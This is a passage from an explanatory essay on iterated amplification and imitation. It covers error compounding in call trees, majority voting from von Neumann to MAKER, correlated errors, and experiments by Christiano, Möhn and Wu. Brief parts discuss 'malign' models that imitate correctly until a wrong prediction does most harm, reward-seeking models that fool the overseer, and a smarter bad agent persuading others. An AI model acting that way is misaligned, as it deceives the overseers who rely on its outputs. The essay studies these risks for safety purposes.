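Cohen presented the method to AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post. In the discussion, Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the assistant's chance of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + τ of the overseer's. The number seemed to grow at least in proportion to 1/τ, and a call tree with N calls might need τ to be about 1/N. For the example tree, this suggests a minimum of roughly 10,000 queries, about the number of steps in a complete demonstration by the overseer. Cohen doubted that either estimate could be improved but had no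 proof. Christiano suggested predictors could perhaps learn from what the overseer would have done elsewhere in the tree, but neither worked this out.

Christiano also described a hard case in which the method needs about 1/w queries. There are N models and N decisions, and at almost every decision a different wrong model predicts something other than the right action, so the learner can't safely decide alone. Cohen agreed and added that the proven bound was even worse, but he considered the case unrealistic because most wrong models would soon make mistakes and be ruled out.

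Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a method whose number of queries doesn't depend on τ. It assumes that the overseer is deterministic and has two possible actions, that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and that *malign* models have a combined weight of at most m. A malign model predicts the overseer correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do the most harm. The assistant acts without asking the overseer only if all remaining models predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than m, a lead too large for malign models alone to produce.

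When it asks, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the answer eliminates about half of the total weight. This can happen only about log₂(1/m) times before the remaining weight is close to m. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, which can happen about m/δ times. With m = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is roughly 10 + 100 = 110 queries.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic people, and expected the number to grow as (m/δ)² for people who act partly at random. But Christiano thought m/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Cohen was more hopeful, because a malign model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, so it ought to be more complicated than an honest one. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for instance if it generates that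 part from a compressed description. They did not resolve the disagreement, and there is no obvious way to measure m or δ for a neural network.

Call trees also make asking the overseer less practical. If the assistant asked at the travel agent's average rate of about 4 percent, it would stop for the overseer about 390 times per question in the example tree. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing without an interruption, it would have to ask at fewer than one step in 93,000.

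### When the overseer outgrows the model

Imitation can also fail because the demonstrator is more capable than the imitator. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and knocks them over 5 percent of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because the person never stacks them slowly. Log loss can't rank the robot's possible policies, since all of them have infinite loss.

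In iterated amplification, the demonstrator improves as training goes on, while X still has to answer in one call. If X can't match the demonstrator's careful comparison of two transit designs, it may learn to copy the occasional poor or evasive answer. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* replies to a related worry that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator. That may be true when the demonstrator is a single person, but an amplified overseer contains several copies of X, so making X bigger also makes the overseer it imitates more capable.

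Running the full tree avoids this particular problem because H′ only has to imitate single steps, but it may still do those steps worse than the person would. *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a forum post about an idealized tree in which a person answers every command (HCH), argues that the best achievable prediction of one person does not generally yield a good prediction of the whole tree. Asking for more demonstrations doesn't fully solve this. When Laskey and colleagues used a model too simple to represent the demonstrator in their grid world, DAgger did better than ordinary demonstrations, but neither method performed as well as the demonstrator.

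One remedy is for the overseer to work in a way that the assistant can copy. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game between a person, an AI system and a second AI that tries to tell their work apart. The person has to complete the task while looking like the AI, and the AI tries to look like the person. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. An overseer would learn to write short, plain task decompositions that the assistant could have written. This can teach only behavior that both can produce, so a robot that can only crawl would learn nothing from a person who can only walk. The person also has to understand how the second AI tells them apart, which could take a lot of work.

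A designer can also raise the difficulty gradually, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, and back off when the model stops learning. This keeps the commands to ones the overseer can answer, but it limits the assistant to what X can learn to do in one call.

*Against mimicry* suggests replacing exact imitation with training the model to produce whatever the overseer rates most highly. The robot could then stack the blocks slowly and get credit for it. But a model that searches for highly rated answers may also find ones that fool the overseer, so this approach depends even more on solving the problem of reliably bad inputs.

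## Correcting errors by voting on each step

Demonstrations on the assistant's own commands can lower ε but will not bring it to zero. Part of the remaining error is random. The model usually splits a given command well but occasionally splits it badly, so a second attempt would probably succeed. Running each step several times and keeping the most common result removes these errors without more demonstrations.

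Voting on each step is much more reliable than voting on the final answer. With ε = 0.0001, all 9,841 calls in the example tree are right 37 percent of the time. If the assistant runs the whole tree three times, at least two of the runs are fully right only 31 percent of the time. If it instead runs each step three times and takes the majority answer before moving on, the whole tree is right about 99.97 percent of the time, with the same number of calls. This assumes that the three attempts at a step fail independently.

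### Von Neumann's majority gates

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. His parts were gates that output one bit and flip it with probability g, the gate noise. To protect a result, he computed it three times and fed the copies into a gate that outputs whichever value occurs at least twice.

If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, the error after the vote follows in three steps:

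1. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³.
2. The output is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most are right and the gate flips. The new error is a′ = g + (1 − 2g)(3a² − 2a³).
3. Voting helps only if a′ is below a. Factoring the difference, as Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, does, gives a′ − a = (1 − 2a)[(1 − 2g)(a² − a) + g]. For a below 1/2 the first factor is positive, so the bracket has to be negative. It gets smaller as a approaches 1/2, where it equals (6g − 1)/4, so it can be negative only if g is below 1/6.

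With g = 0.1 and copies that are wrong 30 percent of the time, one vote lowers the error rate to 27.3 percent. A vote among three such results lowers it to 24.6 percent, and with further rounds it levels off at 14.6 percent. With g = 0.2, voting raises the error rate even when the copies are wrong only 20 percent of the time. The rate rises to 26.2 percent after one round and 30.2 percent after two, and eventually approaches 50 percent.

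This protects a bit but computes nothing new. Von Neumann alternated levels of computing gates with levels of voting gates, and showed that the combination works for g below 0.0073. The exact limit came much later. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, studied formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate, much as each answer in a call tree goes only to its parent. For gates with an odd number k of inputs, they proved that noisy formulas can reliably compute every function of bits if and only if

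g < 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k·C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. The limit is 1/6 for three inputs, a case that Hajek and Weller had settled in 1991, and 23.3 percent for five. "Reliably" is a modest requirement here, since it only keeps the chance of a wrong output below some fixed value under one half. Above the limit, a formula cannot even carry one input bit through many levels.

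When the outputs of an assistant's steps can be compared exactly, ordinary software can count the votes, and the vote's own error rate, g, is practically zero. A three-way vote then reduces a 1 percent error rate to 0.03 percent. The limit matters when outputs differ in wording and another model call has to pick the best one, because that call is itself a noisy gate.

### Reliability amplification

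Christiano proposed a version of this voting for iterated amplification in 2016. In capability amplification, many copies of an agent work together on a larger task. One bad decision can spoil the result, so each round multiplies the failure rate. Reliability amplification is meant to bring the failure rate back down between rounds.

The procedure uses three agents, each of which has a chance ε of being bad, meaning that it works against the others. The agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and then each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Two or more agents are bad with probability about 3ε², in which case the procedure fails. Exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε, and its proposal then wins with probability q. The total failure rate is therefore about 3εq + 3ε².

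Picking at random makes q = 1/3, which does not reduce the failure rate. If the good agents recognize a bad proposal nine times out of ten, q is 0.1, and a failure rate of 1 percent falls to about 0.3 percent. If they always recognize it, the rate falls to 0.03 percent. At best, then, this procedure reduces the failure rate from ε to the order of ε², and Christiano thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely.

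Voting also makes the agents less capable, since they spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. Whether the two kinds of amplification balance depends on which reduction voting achieves:

- If voting takes ε to 3ε², a small enough ε always suffices. Suppose it takes two rounds of capability amplification to make up for the capability lost, and each multiplies the failure rate by 10. The next vote gives 3(100ε)² = 30,000ε², which is an improvement if ε is below 1 in 30,000.
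- If voting only divides the failure rate by a constant R and costs Δ in capability, while capability amplification multiplies the rate by R′ and gains Δ′, the condition is Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R. For example, suppose capability amplification gains 1 unit and multiplies the failure rate by 10, and voting costs 0.3 units and divides the rate by 3. Undoing the damage takes about 2.1 rounds of voting and costs 0.63 units, which leaves a gain of 0.37.

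Christiano thought the second condition was quite plausible but far from certain, and that cascading failures could make the whole approach fail if reliability amplification didn't work. Nobody has measured these four quantities for an agent that answers open-ended questions.

He also argued that such questions are harder to vote on than bits, partly because they have many right answers. One copy of an assistant might split the transit cost question by type of cost, another by year and a third by who pays. All three splits would be fine, although no two match. In Christiano's extreme example, an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent.

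Voting on each step can also fail because an action may be the first step in a plan that only one agent understands. If the vote picks that agent's action and the agent later fails, the others can't take over. The agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The same problem arises when an assistant has written one subcommand and has two more in mind, unless it writes its plan into the call.

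The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. Three ordinary people can't outvote a malicious superintelligence in a discussion, because it will probably persuade them. Even a moderately smarter bad agent could get the others to choose, from two reasonable proposals, the one with a flaw they can't see. Copies of one model are at least evenly matched. But the argument assumes that each agent has a small chance of failing on any given input, and voting makes the results worse on inputs where a model nearly always fails.

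### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the model made all of them correctly.

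MAKER gives every move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk clockwise, and otherwise make the only other legal move. The call returns one move and the resulting position. The system discards responses that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, and it keeps sampling until one answer has k = 3 more votes than any other. That answer becomes the input to the next step.

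Let p be the chance that a single call is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and wins all s steps with probability

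(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

At p = 0.999, a single call per step has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of three succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Raising the required lead, k, by one vote cuts the error per step by a factor of about a thousand, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting also takes little computation, since nearly every step ends after the first three votes. The same formula is encouraging for call trees. If an assistant gets 1 percent of steps wrong and every call has to be right, a lead of three would complete the example tree without an error 99 percent of the time.

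The formula also shows why the steps have to be small. If each call makes m moves, two calls agree on the right answer only if both get all m moves right, and the compute per move needed for a usable vote rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, calls that make 1,000 moves each would need about 23,000 times as much compute per move as calls that make one.

The experiment tests only the part of the problem that voting handles best. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided that a step should be one move, whereas an assistant imitating an overseer has to work out how to split the task. Each step also had only one right answer, so software could compare the votes character by character.

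Errors were also nearly independent, but only after the system discarded long and badly formatted responses. In two test runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. If errors in the full run were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two steps. That number would have been much higher if the system had accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted responses removed many of the shared errors. One step still took 18 votes, and the calls that got it wrong had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

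Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test that looks more like a call tree. The model split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way of combining their answers, then split the simpler problems again, to a depth of five. At each step it produced several candidates and further calls voted for the best one, so the candidates didn't have to match. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This approach might solve the problem of many right answers, but a good way to split a multiplication is much easier to recognize than a good way to split a question about trams.

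### Errors that the votes share

If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. Suppose a call is right 40 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. If the required lead is six, it wins 8 percent of the time. A single step like this limits the success rate of the whole task, however reliable the other steps are.

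In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n checkers have to swap places. They used the same kind of voting with a lead of three and, as in MAKER, put the strategy in the prompt. With OpenAI's o4-mini, voting raised the success rate from 14 to 76 percent for n = 11. For n = 12, the rate rose only from 0 to 16 percent, although the solution has just 168 moves. The model got most moves right almost every time, but it failed more than half the time on a few, and no number of votes can fix those. Its typical mistake was to lose a checker when copying out a long row of identical ones.

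Their remedy is to look ahead. If all the first samples for a move agree, the system accepts it. If not, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on what these longer attempts imply for the disputed move. With this method, the success rate rose to 56 percent for n = 12 and reached 76 percent for n = 13, using four to five times as many tokens. But the check starts only when the samples disagree. On the largest puzzles, the models were so often unanimously wrong that the researchers had to draw 70 samples per step to get any disagreement. Calls in a tree could similarly look ahead by drafting the expected answers to their subcommands before committing to a split.

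Shared errors reduce the value of voting. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two votes have correlation ρ, n votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts at ρ = 0.3, which are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many votes are added. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a more exact limit. As the number of votes grows, the error under majority voting approaches the chance of a situation in which the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation that never pushes their chance of being right below one half only slows the fall in error as votes are added.

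The measured correlation varies widely with the task. In one of the more favorable results, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at difficult science questions, and the part of the error that varies between attempts shrank in inverse proportion to their number. Averaging doesn't reduce the part that all attempts share, which is nearly all of the error in rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 estimates from one small model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones. A question about tram ridership ten years from now is more like these estimates than like a move in a puzzle.

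Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the same study, 30 estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. In Pushkin and Abbé's results, however, the hard moves in Checkers Jumping differed widely between models. Perhaps copying slips differ from model to model, while mistaken beliefs come from training data that the models share.

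Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote so that the errors differ more. *Model Capability Dominates* tried giving each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this did not help.

Voting often helps little on less tidy tasks. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples gained 2.0 percentage points on short programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) studied questions that require combining several facts. In 83.1 percent of the cases where the majority of three agents was wrong, none of the three had found the right answer, so a better way of choosing among their answers would not have helped.

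Checking each answer against something other than another opinion is more promising. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) tested models that solve visual puzzles by drawing the route. Where voting had stopped helping, a second attempt repeated the first one's wrong route 55 percent of the time. Discarding attempts that contained illegal moves let a few short attempts solve 84.7 percent of levels in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 79.2 percent for one full-length attempt. MAKER's discarding of overlong responses works similarly. For an assistant, software could reject a subcommand that names no transit design, or a total that doesn't match its parts, but it could not detect that a split has left out maintenance.

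Aksu calculates that a checker that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones quadruples the odds that an accepted answer is right. If answers start out right 55 percent of the time, those that pass five such checks are right 99.9 percent of the time. By a standard bound, plain voting would need about 1,400 samples to reach the same accuracy. The number of checks needed per call grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. If 99 percent of steps are right to begin with, five checks on each would give the example tree a 90 percent chance of containing no error. However, each check has to bring new evidence, and a copy of the model that reads the same text with the same blind spot adds almost none.

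A vote on whether to accept an answer can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. Setting the required number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, assuming independent errors, reduced the loss by about 13 percent compared with majority voting. An assistant could require near-unanimous approval for a subcommand that would create thousands of further calls, and fewer approvals for one at the bottom of the tree.

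Voting therefore replaces ε with the share of steps on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose ε is 1 percent, and half of that comes from commands that the model gets wrong every time. Voting removes the other half and leaves about 49 wrong steps in the example tree. If a wrong answer spoils its parent's answer with chance s = 0.2, the error at the top is about 1.2 percent, but at s = 0.5 it could be as high as 37 percent. More demonstrations on those commands would help, but an overseer who labels only the steps where the votes were split would never see them, because the copies agree on them.

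## Experiments on imitated decomposition in algorithmic tasks and book summaries

Few researchers have trained a model on demonstrated task decompositions and then examined where its errors came from. The main experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used models far weaker than today's. They are still informative because most of the tasks were simple enough for the researchers to see which step had failed.

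### Imitating programs

Computer programs are the easiest demonstrators to imitate because they make no mistakes and can record every step. Evans and colleagues review a line of work that began with Reed and de Freitas, who trained a *neural programmer-interpreter* on such records. The network learned to add numbers, sort lists and rotate three-dimensional models by predicting, at each step, which subprogram or basic action came next. Reed and de Freitas hoped that a few detailed demonstrations could replace very many labeled answers.

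Their network chose each action partly from its memory of earlier ones, so a longer input produced a history unlike those in training. The only change Cai, Shin and Song (2017) made was to let a program call itself. Each call then did a limited amount of work, and the network's memory reset to zero at the start of every call. On simple tasks, the network then generalized perfectly to inputs outside its training data.

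Short calls with a fresh memory can prevent covariate shift entirely. To add two numbers column by column, a step needs only two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If a network learns all 200, a thousand-digit sum contains no new cases, and ε is zero at any length. By contrast, Neural Program Lattices, which learned partly from records that left out the subprogram calls, could add 500-digit numbers but not 1,000-digit ones. Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer also relies on making the inputs few enough to cover, but nobody knows how to reduce a question about trams to 200 cases.

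### How one mistake reaches the answer

Language models offer no such guarantee, even on arithmetic. The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which imitated worked examples in its prompt without further training. In the first test, GPT-3 simplified nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, one operation at a time. In the second, it evaluated functions that each called a simpler function twice, so each extra level doubled the number of calls. GPT-3 had to work out which calls it needed and then combine their results.

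| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, answered directly | Branched, decomposed | Branched, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Decomposition helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased. EleutherAI noticed that GPT-3 often made only one mistake in a nested expression, that carried through to the final answer. This is expected in arithmetic, where s, the chance that a wrong answer makes its parent's answer wrong, is close to 1.

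If each level added the same risk, each would multiply accuracy by the same factor. In the nested test, the second level multiplied accuracy by 0.59 and the third by 0.44, so the individual steps probably got harder as well. Some of the errors were in formatting, with the share of responses that had unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps rising from 4.5 percent at depth 1 to 46 percent at depth 3. Using a single ε for all depths would therefore have understated the difficulty of the deeper problems.

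EleutherAI also reported that 34, 59 and 80 percent of steps were wrong at the three depths. These figures are almost the same as the shares of wrong final answers, possibly because a step counts as wrong whenever it builds on an earlier mistake. If so, they are poor estimates of ε.

In the branched test, accuracy fell even faster, though not quite as fast as it would if errors were independent. An answer at depth 2 needs two right answers from depth 1. If each is independently right 22 percent of the time, GPT-3 can score at most 4.8 percent, even with no mistakes in combining them. It scored 5.7 percent. At depth 3, the same calculation gives at most 0.3 percent, and it scored 0.9 percent. The two calls use the same function and occasionally the same input, so they probably tend to be right or wrong together. Shared errors make voting less useful, but they help when every subtask has to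 be right, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer trees.

The demonstrations in the branched test also contained mistakes. EleutherAI's sample prompt for the combining step gives f(5) as 5, then uses the correct value, 44. It also rewrites 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 and still gets the correct total, 76. A model that faithfully imitates such examples learns to ignore the answers to its subtasks, so errors in the demonstrations may partly explain the low scores.

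EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems where guessing would score 20 percent. The model scored between 20.8 and 22.5 percent, with or without worked examples. Splitting a task helps only if the model can do some of the pieces, and the published solutions left out the hardest one, which was working out from the text what to calculate.

### Training on answers that nobody checked

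In these arithmetic tests, GPT-3 carried out the steps each time it answered. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues distilled the results, so X had to learn to answer in one call, from answers that H′ had put together out of X's own. They used five tasks and a hand-coded overseer:

| Task | How the overseer splits it | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation k times | Apply it about k/2 times, then about k/2 times again | 7,000 |
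| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find the values of both, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label of a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

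X received the whole problem, such as a list of all 128 connections in a network of 64 points. The overseer saw only questions and answers, but it could ask for basic facts, such as whether two points were connected, and always got correct answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers to the tasks, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification also solved the tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice as much computation per question.

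It therefore needed hundreds or thousands of times fewer outside examples than ordinary supervised learning. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but the system generated these itself. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, since imitating a person might require a good language model.

#### Accuracy by depth

In these tasks, a wrong answer to a subtask usually makes the final answer wrong. A permutation never sends two different items to the same place, so if X gets the first half of the task wrong, the final answer is wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first. The chance s that an error carries through is therefore close to 1. With b = 2 subtasks, sb is about 2, well above the threshold of 1 at which errors start to multiply. In the variables task, if the function that combines two variables has eight equally likely values, a wrong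 input changes the output seven times out of eight, so sb is 1.75.

The permutation task had five levels, from squaring and cubing up to powers between 32 and 63. Suppose X's training adds an error δ at each level. The lowest level needs no help from X, so X's error there is δ. Each higher level depends on two correct answers from the level below, so the errors are roughly 3δ, 7δ, 15δ and 31δ. For X to be 95 percent accurate on the highest powers, δ would have to be about 0.16 percent.

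X's measured accuracy was always lower than that of Amplify(H′, X), the system it was learning to imitate. Amplify(H′, X) was in turn slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down, which suggests that X made very few errors at one level by the time it made progress on the next. The recurrence for distillation assumes that each round leaves a fixed δ, but here X kept training on small problems while it learned larger ones. Because the coded overseer always split tasks correctly, X's errors on small problems could keep shrinking before they compounded in larger ones.

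#### What kept training stable

As the maximum problem size grew from 8 to 64, about half of the training problems were at the current maximum and the rest were smaller, so X stayed accurate on the simple cases that larger answers relied on. Each time the maximum increased, accuracy at that size dropped and then recovered. Supervised learning needed this curriculum too, so the requirement isn't specific to amplification.

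The 85 percent threshold for moving on to larger problems measured X's agreement with Amplify(H′, X), not whether the answers were correct, so X could in principle have moved on after learning wrong answers. For a task with no answer key, such as transit planning, this agreement might be the only measure available.

A second precaution was to answer subquestions with a version of X whose weights were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. If X briefly got worse, few of its new mistakes would then get into its training data. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

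The overseer also checked some of X's answers. To find the distance between two points, it first asked X for the next point on the path. If that point was not directly connected to the starting point, the overseer answered with a question mark. On average, a point was connected to only two others out of 63, so this check would catch nearly all wrong answers chosen at random.

To choose the next point, the overseer asked X for a suggestion, then got an alternative by asking X again or picking a random neighbor. It discarded any suggestion that was not a neighbor and, if both remained, asked X about distances to decide between them. This procedure can produce a usable answer even when X's first suggestion is useless, and a slightly better one when X is already fairly good.

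Christiano and colleagues did not measure how much these checks contributed. The checks are easy to write for a network of points, because the overseer can find out for certain whether two points are connected. A person combining estimates of tram costs has few facts of that kind. The researchers said the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. The experiments did establish that a model can learn from its own unchecked answers without its errors getting out of control, at least when the overseer is always right.

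### An overseer that makes mistakes

Farlamp, a project by the independent researcher Richard Möhn, was meant to test what happens when the overseer is sometimes wrong. Möhn planned to add deliberate overseer failures to the 2018 code and measure whether amplification and distillation made them more or less frequent. The aim was to learn whether the method needs a separate procedure for reliability, such as Christiano's proposed voting scheme. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn writes that the project ran between June 2019 and February 2020 and that Christiano funded much of the work.

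The first experiments used a tiny model and easy tasks. X became more reliable than Amplify(H′, X), the system it was trained to imitate.

This looks like the opposite of the 2018 result, where X was always less accurate than the system it imitated. The results probably differ because random errors in training data tend to average out, while consistent ones do not. If the overseer gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the right answer is still by far the most common. A model that learns these frequencies and gives the most likely answer is therefore right every time. In 2018, the errors in the targets came from X itself, which probably repeated the same mistakes.

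Möhn cautioned that such a small setup yields few insights. The other results either confirmed what Möhn already understood about the code or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning but left the field in March 2020, after two funds rejected applications for further support. The result is therefore only an encouraging sign that distillation need not make an unreliable overseer worse.

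### Books summarized from the bottom up

Wu and colleagues tested decomposition on ordinary language, using human demonstrations. The tree of summaries for a typical book had about 200 passages at the bottom, about 20 combined summaries one level up, and usually three levels above the passages. It required roughly 225 calls in all. A fixed rule split the text, so the model could not make a wrong split.

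Each call also received as many earlier summaries from its own level of the tree as would fit, because later passages often made no sense without them. A false statement in one summary could therefore cause errors in later calls at the same level as well as in calls at higher levels.

To collect training data, the researchers ran their best models on a book, picked a node in the resulting tree and showed a person the text the model would see there. The person either wrote a summary or chose the better of two the model had written. Judging one step was more than 50 times cheaper than judging a whole book, which took a person over 12 hours to read.

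The procedure is close to DAgger, since people responded to inputs that a model had produced and the researchers kept all the earlier data. It differs mainly in that these inputs came from the best existing models rather than from the learner itself. Each newly trained model therefore still met unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues call this problem *auto-induced distributional shift* and did not measure it systematically.

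The researchers responded by training on the lower nodes first. People began with the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, where the text to be summarized does not depend on the model. When those summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the first node that combined them, and later the rest of the tree. They had no fixed rule for moving on and did so whenever the model seemed good enough. This order also saved people from spending time on summaries of nonsense.

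#### Generalizing to the rest of the tree

Some models were trained only on the first combined summary and the passages below it, which made up at most 14 of a book's roughly 225 nodes and included none from the upper levels. They did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The model with the smaller training set also scored slightly higher on an automatic test that used the summaries to answer questions about stories.

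So a change in inputs does not always hurt performance much. Every node in this tree involves the same kind of work, condensing a text by a factor of five or ten, and a model that can combine summaries of passages can evidently combine summaries of summaries too. The commands in a transit study are much less alike, so learning to split questions about construction costs may not teach a model to split questions about ridership.

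#### Errors that built up

The summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than the individual steps. Raters judged each step's summary only against the text the model had been given, so a faithful summary of an earlier mistake could still score well. For whole books, the raters had read the book, and mistakes from every level counted.

Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 percent scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. The weaker behavior-cloned model often produced a list of fragments. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentioned a woman named Laura and her breast cancer but not his election as president. Moving the boundaries between passages also changed the final summary significantly, even when the model always chose the most likely words.

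Some of these failures did not come from imperfect imitation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A person who read only the passage could easily have made the same mistake, and copying that mistake would not count as an error under the definition of ε. More demonstrations from the passage alone would not prevent it.

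Wu and colleagues considered letting people look up the original text when they judged a higher-level summary. This would have helped people notice false statements from lower-level summaries, and a model with the same access could have learned to correct those statements. They decided against it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have made the work harder for people.

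#### Whether labels from higher in the tree helped

Training on the full tree did not work better than training on its first part, and the last and most heavily trained of the large full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. This suggests that demonstrations and comparisons on the model's own outputs do not reliably stop errors from growing.

Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations. Summaries got worse higher up the tree, and people agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Their judgments were therefore least consistent on the inputs where the model most needed help. People and teacher models have similar trouble with a learner's mistakes in robotics and mathematics.

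Another possible cause was the choice of nodes to train on. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning was on passages from the book, which make up almost nine tenths of the calls in a real tree. One model did get better at combining summaries and worse at writing the summaries to be combined. But the final model was worse at every level, which the choice of nodes does not easily explain. The researchers had done little tuning of the largest models, and they could not rule out a programming error or bad luck.

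The experiment therefore doesn't show whether labels on a model's own inputs reduce errors in a tree. A fair test would compare a model trained on inputs from human-written summaries with one trained on inputs from its own summaries, using the same number of labels at each level. Wu and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

#### Cloning compared with reinforcement learning

The researchers used the written summaries for behavior cloning. They used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two summaries people would prefer, and then trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. On whole books, reinforcement learning clearly beat cloning for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and beat it by less for a 6-billion-parameter model. But the models trained by reinforcement learning had also trained on much more data.

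A fairer test used the smaller model and only the opening passages. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as cloning with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than cloning with 20,000 demonstrations. People needed only 1.8 minutes per comparison, against about 6.5 minutes per demonstration.

Compounding errors cannot explain why reinforcement learning did better than cloning on the opening passages, because these are at the bottom of the tree and there are no lower calls to pass errors up. A likelier reason is that cloning teaches the model to imitate all the demonstrations, including the weaker ones, while comparisons teach it to prefer the better of its own attempts. Reinforcement learning proved difficult at the higher levels, where it would have had to deal with accumulated errors. Each node was also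 a separate training task, so training did not penalize a mistake in a passage summary for making the summaries above it worse.

### Finding and fixing the faulty step

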